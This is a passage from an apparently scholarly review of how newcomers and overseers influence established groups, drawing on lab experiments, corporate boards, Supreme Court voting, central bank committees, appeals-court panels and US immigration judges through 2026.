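In the studies described so far, newcomers arrived one at a time. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, asked how many people it takes to overturn a convention if they act together and never give in. In ten online groups of about 20 people, they showed participants a picture of a face and paid them for choosing the same name for it as their partner. Partners changed every round. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began insisting on a different one. The researchers varied the share of confederates from group to group.

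Confederates failed to change the name their group used when they made up less than a quarter of it, but once they reached a quarter, most of the others soon switched. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, standard economic analysis implies that 51% would have to initiate the change.

The threshold can be so much lower because people judge what is normal from the few people they have met recently. Suppose each participant remembers her last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group are confederates and everyone else still uses the old name, the chance that at least three of the five used the new one is about 3%. If 25% are confederates, it is about 10%. Each person who switches makes further switches more likely, so a 25% minority can start a cascade before a 15% minority has won over anyone.

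This calculation depends heavily on memory. If participants remember fifteen partners instead of five, a 25% minority has less than a 2% chance of persuading any given participant at the start. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, the threshold also rises with memory length, so it isn't always 25%. An institution with written precedents and staff who remember the last thirty years would presumably need a larger minority.

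If a quarter of the members were enough to change a board of nine, three reformers would do, but the median-voter model would require five. Three reformers can't count on prevailing, however. Participants in Centola's experiment only wanted to use the same name as their partner, whereas directors may oppose a safety rule because they think it will cost the company money, and they can outvote the reformers without having to agree with them. Directors also know that the reformers are outnumbered six to three, while Centola's participants met one partner at a time and couldn't see how few people were pushing the new name.

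*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants' preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm. Each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the disadvantage of acting differently from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon a norm that had become harmful. Many groups kept such a norm even though their members would have been better off without it. Groups did better when their members had a common understanding of the benefits of change. A newcomer to a board where several directors privately doubt a policy might therefore achieve more by getting them to say so in the same meeting than by bringing a new argument.

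### What students in short tasks can show

Laboratory researchers decide who joins which group, so their results are good evidence that failure, shared identity or the label on a role can change how a group treats a newcomer. But the results don't reliably indicate how large the effect would be among people with careers and budgets at stake.

The experiments may underestimate the influence of overseers who have formal powers. A student who joins a team of aircraft monitors can only make suggestions, which her teammates may ignore without consequence. A judge's colleagues may ignore her arguments, but they still have to count her vote, and a regulator can demand documents from an unwilling company. Overseers with such powers can have an effect without being liked or believed. The same powers might also make people more guarded, and managers may tell less to a director they fear than to one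 they consider harmless.

Members of a team folding paper boats don't lose a bonus if the newcomer is right. The experiments also end within hours or days, whereas overseers serve for years. A career official who expects the new agency head to leave in two years can wait until then, but the students in these groups had no reason to wait.

The biggest problem with using these experiments to study absorption is that in most of them the dissenter was a confederate following instructions. Centola and colleagues told their confederates to keep insisting on a new name, and Choi and Levine told theirs to propose a new strategy. These experiments show how a group responds when a dissenter holds firm, but they can't show how often a real dissenter would.

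### When directors in a minority gain influence

In *How Experience and Network Ties Affect the Influence of Demographic Minorities* (2000), Westphal and Milton studied outside directors (those not employed by the company) at large and medium-sized US firms. They sent a questionnaire to 1,312 directors in April 1995. Of these, 564 replied, and 526 had complete enough background data for the analysis.

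Westphal and Milton counted a director as a minority if fewer than half the board shared her functional background, industry background, education, race or gender. The same director could be in the minority on one characteristic and in the majority on another. This definition helps in thinking about safety experts on boards, because colleagues can dismiss people for their professional background as well as for their race or gender. In Westphal and Milton's example, directors from marketing may write off those from finance as "number crunchers" who don't understand customers.

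Minority directors had more influence if they had been in the minority on other boards. Westphal and Milton argued that such directors learn to begin an argument with something everyone on the board has in common, such as being shareholders. Experience in the majority on other boards reduced their influence. A director used to having colleagues build on her ideas may be unprepared for a board that responds to them with silence.

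Minority directors had more influence when the majority directors had been in the minority elsewhere, perhaps because those colleagues knew what it was like. Minority directors also gained influence if they sat with majority directors on another board, or if both sat on boards with the same third person.

These results support those of the experiment by Kane, Argote and Levine, in a setting where much more was at stake. In both, people listened more to a newcomer with whom they had something in common. Those who appoint overseers therefore face a trade-off, because a candidate with no ties to the existing directors looks more independent but, on this evidence, is less likely to be listened to.

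Westphal and Milton measured influence mainly by asking directors for their own opinion, with questions such as how far they influenced strategic decisions. To check these answers, the researchers asked both the chief executive and outside directors at 188 companies about the influence of the board as a whole. The two agreed closely, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83, and the main results also held when chief executives supplied the ratings. But institutional investors were pressing companies to have more diverse boards at the time, so both chief executives and directors had reason to describe their boards as lively.

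In another check, directors who reported more influence were more likely to remain on the board two years later (correlation 0.33). Many of the newcomers whom colleagues ignore may therefore leave, and a survey of sitting directors would then make minorities look more successful than they are. Well-connected directors may also be more capable, so their ability, rather than the shared board seats, might explain some of their influence.

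A more serious limitation for the question of absorption is that the survey measured how much influence directors said they had, but not what they used it for. Suppose a director joins as a sceptic of the company's expansion plans, becomes friends with the majority and comes to share their enthusiasm. Her colleagues now consult her on everything. She would truthfully report a great deal of influence, even though the board was following the same strategy it would have followed without her.

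In Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale's study, outsiders improved the group's accuracy because they were outsiders. A director who acts on Westphal and Milton's findings by playing down what sets her apart may therefore win more arguments but do less to make her colleagues reconsider their views. Neither study measured both effects, so it is hard to say which would matter more on a real board.

### Social distancing

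Colleagues may accept newcomers but still treat them coolly for using their power. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) surveyed directors of large US companies in 1999 about what happened after they took part in changes that gave a board more control over its managers, such as splitting the jobs of chief executive and board chair or dismissing a chief executive. Many of these directors also sat on other boards. Westphal and Khanna found that fellow directors on those boards tended to treat them coolly, for instance by leaving them out of informal conversations or not asking for their opinion. Westphal and Khanna called this social distancing.

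Directors who had experienced it were less likely to take part in such changes again. They may have learned the consequences of acting on their views without changing their minds about corporate governance. Their later votes would look the same if they had changed their minds, so a voting record can't show whether colleagues persuaded or frightened them.

In the laboratory, Zucker's students kept to the high estimates although nobody punished them for doing otherwise, whereas the company directors in the survey apparently did punish dissent, on behalf of managers at other companies. This finding also makes it harder to apply the 25% threshold directly to boards. Three reforming directors out of nine may well be enough if they hold firm, but they have a reason to give in if reform loses them friends on their other boards.

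Directors who want more board seats have a further reason for caution. A study by Westphal and Stern, which Emerald Publishing summarised, found that directors gained seats most efficiently by flattering the people who controlled appointments and not trying to control managers' decisions. Some newcomers also get less guidance. University of Michigan's *Women and minority corporate directors lack mentoring* (2013) describes research by McDonald and Westphal in which white male incumbents mentored women and members of racial minorities less than they mentored other new directors. A newcomer without a mentor might break an unwritten rule without knowing it existed.

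These surveys can't fully separate the effect of reform from the character of the reformers. Directors who push out a chief executive may be more abrasive than average, and colleagues on other boards might have avoided them anyway. Westphal and Khanna also relied on directors' own accounts of how others treated them, and a director who feels a reform has made him unpopular may notice slights he would otherwise have missed.

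Connections between boards can also spread reform. *Defections from the Inner Circle* (Westphal and Zajac, 1997) used about ten years of data on major US companies to study chief executives who served as directors elsewhere. These directors typically protect fellow chief executives from interference. But those whose own boards had taken more control over them no longer had much reason to defend other chief executives' autonomy, and they were more inclined to support the same change at other companies.

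The network of connections between corporate boards has since changed. Benton's research, reported in Ciciora (2016), *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment*, links managers' continuing control of US companies up to 2006 to these connections. Chu and Davis (2016) found that during the 2000s companies became less keen to recruit directors who already sat on several boards. The "inner circle" of well-connected directors disappeared, and companies became less connected to one another. A director who supports a reform today probably sits on fewer other boards where other directors could shun them.

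Social distancing should be weaker still where overseers don't depend on one another for their next appointment. A judge with life tenure may dislike being shunned by her colleagues, but they can't deny her a seat on another court.

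## Voting records of judges and central bankers

Many justices of the US Supreme Court serve for decades, and their votes are public, so researchers can look for changes that are too slow to observe in a laboratory experiment. Central bankers serve shorter terms, but some of their committees also publish each member's votes. Researchers can use these records to study whether new members change after they arrive and whether they change how their colleagues vote.

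### The dispute over new justices

An acclimation effect, or freshman effect, is a difference between a judge's behaviour in the first years and later on. Scheb and Ailshie describe it as the uncertainty and vacillation one might expect of a newcomer who doesn't yet know a group's norms. The idea goes back to Snyder's 1958 study of the court's blocs. Howard also saw the effect in Frank Murphy, who joined the court in 1940, and described the early Murphy as "a self-conscious freshman" given to equivocation (quoted in Stefko and Hurwitz, *Acclimation and Attitudes*, 2004).

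Later studies contradicted one another. Hagle (1993), in *"Freshman effects" for Supreme Court justices*, attributed this mainly to the choice of baseline. Some studies had compared new justices with their colleagues, while he preferred to compare them with their own later records.

To see whether being new affects how a justice votes, her early votes have to be compared with her own later votes, not just with her colleagues' votes. Suppose a new justice votes for the conservative side 80% of the time in her first term, while her colleagues average 55%. If she keeps voting that way 80% of the time for twenty years, she stood out in her first term because she was conservative, not because she was new. Another new justice might vote conservative 55% of the time in her first term, the same as her colleagues, and 75% of the time ever after. Her voting changed a great deal, but comparing her first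 term with her colleagues' votes wouldn't show it.

A judge's own earlier record is a better baseline than her colleagues' votes for detecting whether she has changed. But the cases she hears in her fifteenth year differ from those in her first, whereas colleagues in the same term hear the same cases.

Comparing newcomers with their colleagues is more useful for studying how a court divides its work. Bowen and Scheb (1993), in *Freshman Opinion Writing on the U.S. Supreme Court, 1921-1991*, found no significant difference between new and senior justices in the majority opinions they were assigned. In the most recent years studied, new justices received somewhat fewer, but these were as difficult as their colleagues'.

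Hagle used justices' own voting records to show that most of them voted unstably in their first year. Wood, Keith and colleagues (1998), in *"Acclimation effects" for Supreme Court justices*, compared the first two years of 25 justices who joined between 1888 and 1940 with the rest of their service. They expected a stronger effect than in the modern era but found a weaker one. Justices who had never been judges were especially prone to unstable voting, above all in cases about the power of the courts, which suggests that some of the instability came from learning the job.

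Shipan (2000) doubted that the effect was general. In *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices*, Epstein, Quinn and colleagues (2008) disagreed but accepted his criticism of the usual test, which compares a justice's first term with the average of all later ones. For example, a justice might side with defendants in 40% of cases in her first term, 60% over the next ten terms and 20% over the ten after that. Her later average would also be 40%, so the test would show no change.

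Stefko and Hurwitz looked at precedent instead of ideology. They built on work by Segal and Spaeth, who had checked whether justices who dissented from a decision later voted in line with it. Justices who did so had presumably put the precedent above their own preferences, and Segal and Spaeth found that this was rare. Stefko and Hurwitz found that newcomers followed precedent significantly more often than long-serving justices did. The difference faded gradually over a justice's career, without any fixed period of adjustment. Even among newcomers, ideology had much more influence than precedent.

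On this measure, new judges begin by deferring to the court's earlier decisions and defer less as they settle in. If absorption were the main process, they should instead fit in better over time. The proposed explanation is that lower-court judges have to follow precedent or risk reversal, and they bring this habit to a court that no higher court can reverse.

### How far justices drift

Researchers also have to separate changes in a justice's views from changes in the cases she hears. Epstein and colleagues imagine a moderate justice whose views stay the same, but who supports defendants in one out of ten search cases in her first term and nine out of ten in her second because the cases differ.

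A justice who stays at 0 on a scale from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive) can still vote differently from one term to the next if the cases change. For example, in the first term, a lower court has excluded evidence, a ruling at −2, and the justices can replace it with an alternative at 0. The cut point is halfway between the two, at −1. Anyone to the right of it prefers the alternative, so she votes against the defendant. In the second term, a lower court has approved a search without a warrant, a ruling at 2, and the alternative is again at 0. The cut point is now 1, and she is to the left of it, so she votes for the defendant.

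Martin-Quinn scores, named after two political scientists on Epstein's team, are an attempt to solve this problem by estimating the positions of justices and the cut points of cases together. The only data are the justices' votes in each case. A computer starts with a provisional position for each justice in each term and works out which cut points would fit the votes. It then revises the positions to fit those cut points, and repeats both steps many times. This produces a large sample of plausible estimates, so each score comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

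The model allows justices to move between terms but treats small moves as more likely than large ones. Its scores run from about −6 for William Douglas to about 4 for Clarence Thomas, and they depend on how justices vote relative to one another. If one justice starts siding with colleagues she used to oppose, her score changes, but if all nine start voting for defendants more often, the model attributes most of the change to the cases. The scores would therefore be poor at detecting a drift that the whole court shared.

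Epstein and colleagues applied the scores to the 26 justices appointed since 1937 who had served at least ten terms. For each later term, they calculated the probability that the justice was more conservative than in her first term, and counted a change as significant if that probability was above 97.5% or below 2.5%. By their tenth year, 22 of the 26 differed significantly from their first-term position in most of the terms that followed it. The older comparison with a later average would have identified 24, so the high figure doesn't depend on the new test.

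Harry Blackmun, whom commentators had called a "Minnesota Twin" of the conservative Warren Burger, scored 1.86 in his first term and averaged −0.19 afterwards. David Souter moved sharply to the left by his second term, when he joined a 5–4 majority against clergy-led prayer at public school graduations. If the case had arrived a year earlier, he would probably have voted to allow the prayer, and the court might have allowed it. Antonin Scalia's shift to the right mattered much less, because in two of the three prominent cases that the study examined, he would probably have voted the same way at any point in his career.

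Little of this movement looks like absorption. If the court drew newcomers towards its centre, conservatives would move left and liberals would move right. Of the 22 justices, eleven became more liberal, nine became more conservative and two moved in both directions. But Scalia, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall all started well away from the centre and moved further from it.

The timing varied as well. Sandra Day O'Connor's position stayed fairly stable for nearly ten years and then became more liberal. Scheb and Ailshie were therefore right that the court had not absorbed her in her first three terms, but those terms were a poor guide to the rest of her career. In an earlier paper, members of the same team estimated that if she had kept her first-term views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote that upheld the University of Michigan law school's affirmative action programme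 in 2003.

Frank Murphy was the only justice whose score never differed significantly from his first-term score, even though Howard described him as wavering over his votes as a newcomer.

Epstein and colleagues could not predict which way a justice would move. They mention Baum's suggestion that Republican appointees from outside Washington are more likely to move left than those who already live there. If he is right, some of the change may come from a justice's new social circle, which a study of only her colleagues would miss.

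### New members of the Bank of England's committee

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates by majority vote. *First Impressions Matter* (Hansen and McMahon, 2016) found that members became significantly less likely to vote for the higher of the rates under consideration after an initial period of service. Hansen and McMahon argue that new members were signalling, voting for higher rates at first to convince the public that they were tough on inflation. The change in their votes could easily look like absorption, in which strict newcomers learn to go along with more relaxed colleagues.

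Central bankers care about such beliefs because firms and workers set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect. In the model, a member's payoff in each period is

u = −l(π) + θ(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected, and l(π) is the loss from missing the inflation target. The last term represents the boost to output when inflation is higher than people expected, and θ is the weight the member puts on it. For any given rate of inflation, lower expectations are therefore worth more to a member with a high θ, known as a dove, than to a hawk. A member with θ = 2 gains twice as much from them as one with θ = 1, and a member with θ = 0 gains nothing.

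The public doesn't know a new member's policy preference. If she votes for a high rate, people think she is tougher on inflation and expect less of it, which gives her an incentive to vote for higher rates than she would otherwise choose. After she has served for a while, she loses this incentive and votes closer to her own preference. The model predicts that members will shift towards lower rates over time, and that doves will shift more than hawks.

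Hansen and McMahon could not test this by counting votes alone, since members might vote for lower rates because inflationary pressure had eased or because they had become better at reading the economy. They therefore estimated both factors separately from each member's cut-off, the amount of evidence of inflationary pressure she needs before voting for the higher rate. On average, experienced members had a higher cut-off than new ones, and the increase was larger for doves.

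That second result is hard to reconcile with absorption. If colleagues had pulled newcomers towards a common position, hawks and doves would have moved closer together, but they ended up further apart.

In a working-paper version, Hansen and McMahon (2011) rejected two other explanations, that members were growing more confident in their own information or that they were learning how the economy works. The pattern also didn't fit a wish to please colleagues or advance a career, and they found no evidence of capture by industry. But they inferred the motive from members' votes, and a member who softened for a reason outside these models might have a similar voting record.

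According to another version of *First Impressions Matter*, signalling raised new members' probability of voting for high rates by up to 35%. Simulations suggest that this would affect the committee's decisions too. After a five-year business cycle, a committee with signalling had a 93% chance of setting a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point higher than one without it. It also made fewer mistakes, 4.0 on average over five years compared with 6.3. These simulations assume that members ignore how their early votes might influence colleagues. (The committee's actual members did not seem to react to one another's past votes.)

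Hansen and McMahon suggest that a new financial regulator might crack down early to convince banks that she will punish risky practices. If the banks believe this, they may give up those practices, and she can then be milder. Her votes would soften while the banks' conduct stayed better than before. A researcher who had only her voting record might wrongly conclude that the agency had absorbed her.

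### How colleagues vote after a newcomer arrives

Byron White, who saw 13 new colleagues arrive during his 31 years on the Supreme Court, liked to say that each one made it "a different court", according to History News Network's *New Member of Supreme Court Brings More Than Just One Vote*. In the simplest voting models, a newcomer changes only her own seat's vote and perhaps the court's median. White seems to have meant that the other justices changed as well.

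*Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* (Meinke and Scott, 2007) describes how Justice Tom Clark dealt with evidence from illegal searches. In 1949, shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court, it declined to make state courts exclude such evidence. Clark wrote in 1954 that he would have voted the other way in 1949, but he followed the decision "with great reluctance" and hoped that strict adherence might produce converts. In 1961, with new colleagues on the bench, he wrote the majority opinion that overturned it, so his vote had changed even though, by his own account, his view had not.

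Earlier work by Baum found that replacing justices could not alone explain how the court's voting changed. After at least five of eight changes in membership between 1949 and 1980, the justices who stayed also contributed by voting differently. But Baum could not tell whether these justices had changed their positions or were hearing different cases.

Meinke and Scott therefore followed individual justices through two series of similar cases. One concerned police searches and the other confessions, in cases that followed *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which had required police to warn suspects of their rights. For each justice, they recorded whether she voted for the same side as in the previous case of the series. They also took account of whether the search had been more intrusive, or the interrogation more coercive, than the one before. They then compared terms in which newcomers had just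 moved the court's median with all other terms. The figures below are for a justice at an average distance from the median:

| Series and previous vote | Chance of switching in other terms | Chance after the median moved |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, for the defendant | 41% | 56% |
| Searches, for the prosecution | 27% | 37% |
| Confessions, for the defendant | 46% | 66% |
| Confessions, for the prosecution | 18% | 26% (not a statistically significant increase) |

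The chances are high because they are calculated for a justice with a short run of consistent votes. In search cases, justices with longer runs switched less often.

Switching increased in both directions, so the effect on decisions is hard to predict. Suppose eight justices remain on the court, five of whom voted for the prosecution in the last search case and three for the defendant, and the percentages in the table apply to all of them. In an ordinary term, about 1.4 of the five and 1.2 of the three would switch. After the median has moved, about 1.8 of the five and 1.7 of the three would. The expected number of switches rises from 2.6 to 3.5, but switches in opposite directions almost cancel out, so the defendant gains only about 0.15 votes both before and after the median moves.

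Newcomers therefore seem to unsettle their colleagues' voting. The study doesn't show whether they also persuade them, because Meinke and Scott counted any switch after any move of the median and did not test whether colleagues moved in the newcomer's direction. They list several possible reasons for switching. A newcomer may bring arguments that her colleagues hadn't considered, or her colleagues may want to establish good relations with her. A justice who has just lost her majority may also vote with the other side to keep some influence over the opinion's content. The study can't separate these reasons, only the first of which requires a justice to change her mind.

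The evidence was weaker when Meinke and Scott included newcomers who had not moved the median. In search cases, the increase in switching was no longer significant. In confession cases, justices who had sided with the defendant were still more likely to switch. When Meinke and Scott counted the first two terms after a change instead of one, they found no significant effect in confession cases, and in search cases only the increase in switches towards the prosecution remained significant. Perhaps the effect on colleagues fades quickly, although two-term windows also overlap with other arrivals.

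A newcomer may affect a court more when its members work closely together. Meinke and Scott expected smaller effects on the High Court of Australia, which had no tradition of conferring on cases and whose judges often wrote separate opinions. Appeals courts that assign a different group of judges to each case allow a cleaner test.

### What happens before the vote

The Supreme Court chooses most of the cases it hears, so a new justice can influence which ones it takes. If she persuades colleagues to leave a precedent alone, no case on it may reach a vote. If she joins a new majority eager to revisit the precedent, that majority may pick cases that test its limits, and justices who would have supported the precedent in an ordinary case may start voting against it. Judging by their votes, they would appear to have changed position even if their views had stayed the same. Meinke and Scott's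 measures of intrusiveness and coercion only partly account for this, because cases can differ in many other ways.

Justices also bargain after they have chosen a case. In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), Harlan Stone planned to write separately but dropped the plan after Owen Roberts deleted a passage about state regulation of solicitation from the court's opinion. Stone changed what the opinion said, but his recorded vote shows only that he joined a unanimous court. New justices may also waver at this stage. Maltzman and Wahlbeck, whose work Meinke and Scott draw on, found that new justices were more likely than others to switch sides between the private first vote and the final one.

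Houston, Li and Johnson (2021) studied the terms from 1955 to 2018 and found that new justices spoke less often during oral argument than senior colleagues, and interrupted them less. New justices may have firm views from the start but still be cautious about pressing them in public.

Unanimous decisions are especially difficult to interpret. Nine justices may vote the same way because the case is easy, because they have compromised on the wording, or because they disapprove of open disagreement. *Consensual Norms and the Freshman Effect on the United States Supreme Court* (Bowen, 1995) describes a tradition of "no dissent unless necessary" under Chief Justices William Taft and Charles Hughes, which kept separate opinions rare between 1921 and 1940. A new justice who learned this rule might have suppressed disagreements for years.

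This could help explain why Wood and colleagues found a weaker acclimation effect among justices who joined before 1940. When nearly all justices vote together, the voting records of newcomers and veterans look much the same, whatever the justices think. Excluding unanimous decisions removes the cases in which a newcomer gave way completely, but including them risks counting easy cases as evidence of conformity.

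### How published transcripts changed new members' behaviour

Transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, provide a rare record of what members say before they vote. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that the archives held transcripts of the meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these, and later agreed to publish all future transcripts after five years.

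*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses a natural experiment to compare meetings in which members thought they were speaking privately with meetings in which they knew outsiders would read their words. Greenspan had feared that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meetings did become more scripted and less interactive, and members used more numbers.

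The economy was changing at the same time, which could have altered the discussion anyway. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared the change among less experienced members with the change among veterans, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in inflation. They expected publication to matter more to newcomers, who had not yet established a reputation. To measure what each member talked about, they used an algorithm that sorted words that tended to occur together into topics.

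Publishing the transcripts affected newcomers differently in the two main parts of a meeting. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, the less experienced ones began to use more numbers and cover more topics, relative to the veterans. In the discussion of strategy, where members speak with less preparation, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of dissent. Knowing that outsiders would read the transcripts seems to have made them prepare more and take fewer risks in the debate.

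New members at the Bank of England seem to have voted for higher rates to show the public that they were tough on inflation. New members of the American committee became more cautious, perhaps because a half-formed remark in a debate could make them look incompetent. Theories of reputation also suggest that people who are sure of their own ability may exaggerate their disagreements to stand out, instead of becoming cautious.

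Hansen and colleagues examined whether better preparation made up for the conformity. They counted a member as influential if other members later discussed topics she had raised, and gave more weight to those who were influential themselves. By this measure, less experienced members gained influence after publication, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers concluded that the benefit from preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

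However, members can influence which topics are discussed without influencing interest rates. Greenspan may have discussed a newcomer's unemployment figures only to explain why they didn't change his mind. A member who brings better figures but keeps quiet about strategy may improve her colleagues' forecasts while leaving the decision to them.

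## Natural experiments in who oversees

Supreme Court justices and central bankers sit with the same colleagues for years, so nobody can observe how those colleagues would have voted in the same term if a new member had not joined. The US courts of appeals come closer to allowing that comparison because they rotate judges from a larger bench through three-judge panels. A male judge therefore hears some cases with a woman and others with only men, for reasons that have little to do with the cases.

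### One woman on a panel of three

Boyd, Epstein and Martin used this rotation in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010) to look for a panel effect, a change in a judge's vote caused by who else sits on the case. They collected votes in 13 areas of law, from abortion to shareholders' liability for company debts. In each area they compared the votes of men on all-male panels with those of men who sat with at least one woman (almost always exactly one).

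Twelve of the 13 areas of law showed no consistent difference. In workplace sex discrimination cases, male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff if a woman sat with them. The estimates imply that men supported the plaintiff about 30% of the time on all-male panels and about 43% of the time on mixed ones.

Boyd and colleagues did not assume that judges were assigned to cases entirely at random. Semi-retired judges hear a growing share of cases. The regional circuits also differ, so a circuit with many women might have more liberal men. The researchers matched each man's vote on a mixed panel with a vote by a similar man on an all-male panel, in the same year and after the same kind of ruling by the lower court. The raw votes had suggested that sitting with a woman affected how men voted in disability and death-penalty cases, but this effect disappeared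 after matching. Matching made little difference to the results in sex discrimination cases.

Random assignment makes judges comparable only within the pool they are drawn from. In *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, Erikson (2022) reanalysed the same data, comparing mixed panels only with all-male panels from the same circuit and period, and found an effect of similar size.

A simple calculation shows how these votes could affect a panel's decisions. If three men vote independently and each supports the plaintiff 30% of the time, the plaintiff wins 22% of cases. If a woman who supports plaintiffs 44% of the time, as the women in the study did, replaces one of the men and the other two vote as before, the plaintiff wins 27% of cases. If the two men's support also rises to 43%, the plaintiff wins 40%. More than two-thirds of the woman's effect on outcomes in this calculation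 comes from the change in her colleagues' votes. The figures are only a rough guide, because real judges discuss a case before they vote.

Boyd and colleagues set out four theories of how women might affect a court. If women have a distinct outlook on society, they should vote differently from men in most areas of law. If they see themselves as representing women, they should vote differently in cases about abortion, harassment and affirmative action as well as discrimination. If legal training and the job make all judges alike, women and men should vote the same way. The fourth theory is that women have useful information about discrimination from their careers in a male-dominated profession, and that male colleagues find it credible. Only this theory predicts that men will change their votes, and it predicts this only for discrimination cases, where men's votes did change.

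But the votes don't show what happened in the judges' conference. A man might side with a female colleague to keep the peace, or because he expects her to return the favour. Panels of two women and one man would help to test this, because the man would have a reason not to dissent alone, but there were too few of them. Erikson found that when judges sided with female plaintiffs, women were better than men at getting male colleagues to vote with them. This fits the information theory, though a man might also defer to a woman on this subject to avoid embarrassment.

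Ideology is another possible explanation. Boyd and colleagues matched the men whose votes they studied, but the women on these courts were more liberal than the men on average, so a man assigned to sit with a woman also tended to have a more liberal colleague. If ideology fully explained the effect, a similar effect should have appeared in affirmative action or sexual harassment cases, and it didn't.

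The true effect may also be larger than 14 points, for two reasons. Defendants who learn that a woman is on the panel may settle, leaving the judges with cases that defendants expect to win. And men who have often sat with women may apply what they learned when they sit on all-male panels, which would make men's votes on the two kinds of panel more alike. The study was not designed to detect such lasting change.

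### Immigration judges: more of them, different ones, or new rules

A US immigration judge decides alone whether a person may stay in the country, so a new judge has no panel to persuade. As an employee of the Department of Justice, she has much less protection than an appeals court judge. The attorney general, who heads the department, can take any case from the Board of Immigration Appeals, decide it himself and bind every immigration judge to the result.

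During Donald Trump's first term, his administration hired many more immigration judges, changed how it chose them and made heavy use of its power to set precedent. *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* (Hausman, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how each change affected the number of people judges ordered to leave the country.

Hiring had a large effect. The administration cut the time to hire a judge from almost two years to about nine months, and the number of judges rose from 289 in January 2017 to 466 in early 2020. Congress funded this with little dispute because many Democrats also wanted a smaller backlog. Most completed cases end in a removal order, so more judges meant more removals even if each judge was no harsher. A 10% increase in active judges in a given quarter was correlated with about 9% more removal orders. A rise in arrivals at the border could have affected both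 figures, but under Trump the hiring began well before arrivals rose.

To examine the choice of judges, Hausman and colleagues compared Trump's appointees with Barack Obama's. The two groups differed in where they worked and which cases they heard, and some courts order removal far more often than others, whoever the judges are. Before adjusting for these differences, 73% of Obama's appointees ordered removal less often than the median Trump appointee in cases of people who had never been detained.

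The two groups were not assigned by lottery, so the researchers compared cases that began in the same month at the same court. They assumed that such cases reach judges regardless of which president appointed them. New judges start with empty dockets and may receive more new cases, which can end quickly in removal orders when someone fails to appear. To account for this, the researchers also counted only orders made within 12 or 18 months. With those limits, the difference between the two presidents' appointees was no longer statistically significant, and an effect as large as three percentage points was unlikely.

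Which judge hears a case can still matter enormously, even if the president who appointed the judge hardly matters. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that analyses federal data, found that San Francisco had the widest gap in asylum grant rates between judges on the same court. The most generous judge there granted asylum in 97.1% of cases.

It would be tempting to conclude that the courts had absorbed Trump's appointees, but these judges may not have arrived with different views. Hausman and colleagues found political donations for about a third of each president's appointees. By that measure Trump's were slightly more liberal than Obama's, and both groups looked much like American lawyers in general. (The missing two-thirds include many former military lawyers, who are more conservative on average and hard to trace because they move so often.)

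Career officials, many of whom had served under earlier presidents, still did the first sorting of candidates. Most judges also came from the local legal profession. Among Trump's appointees, 57% had gone to law school or passed the bar in the state where they served. In the mid-2000s George W. Bush's administration had taken hiring away from career officials, and the judges hired that way ordered removal 3.1 percentage points more often than his other appointees. Adjusting for time and place reduced the gap to about half a point, or two points in another version of the analysis. The adjusted gap was only marginally significant, so the researchers could measure little effect even from openly political selection.

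New precedents had much clearer effects. In June 2018 the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, ruled that people fleeing domestic or gang violence would generally not qualify for asylum. Many claims from Central America rest on such violence and few from China do, so the grant rate for Chinese applicants can be used to estimate what would probably have happened without the ruling. The grant rate for Central Americans fell suddenly, while the rate for Chinese applicants did not. Central Americans kept applying at the same rate, so the fall came from a change in how judges decided their cases.

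Another of his rulings ended administrative closure, by which judges could put a deportation case on hold indefinitely, and it also changed judges' behaviour at once. In a third, he told judges to grant fewer postponements but left them to decide when one was justified, and their behaviour did not immediately change. Judges have little left to decide once they are told that a category of claim no longer qualifies, but a judge told to be stricter about postponements can still find that the case before her meets the stricter standard.

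### Asylum decisions after the dismissals of 2025 and 2026

In Trump's second term, the administration also dismissed many immigration judges. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, about 38% of those serving before. Under Joe Biden, about 5% had left each year. By June 2026, the administration had added 192 permanent and 53 temporary judges that fiscal year. Only 43% of the judges deciding asylum cases had been immigration judges before Trump returned to office.

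Judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026 and granted 5.5%. They gave asylum to 771 people that month, less than a quarter of the number three years earlier, even though they decided more cases.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and the grant rate had already dropped from over 50% to 32% during Biden's presidency. It then fell by nearly half between August 2024 and August 2025, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent*. TRAC found that Trump hired no new immigration judges in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, so the judges he appointed in his second term can't explain this later drop.

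Dismissals might explain some of it, because they were not random. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the New York judges fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum in 85.5% of cases on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's earlier average. Removing such judges lowers a court's grant rate even if the remaining judges decide cases as they did before. Suppose two judges grant asylum in 85% of their cases, eight others grant it in 60%, and all hear the same number of cases. The court's grant rate is 65%. If the two lenient judges are fired and the others take over their cases, the rate falls to 60%.

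But judges who kept their jobs also denied more claims. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. Since these are the same judges at both dates, changes in who was on the bench can't explain the increase. Part of the increase may predate the dismissals, because the comparison starts in 2021.

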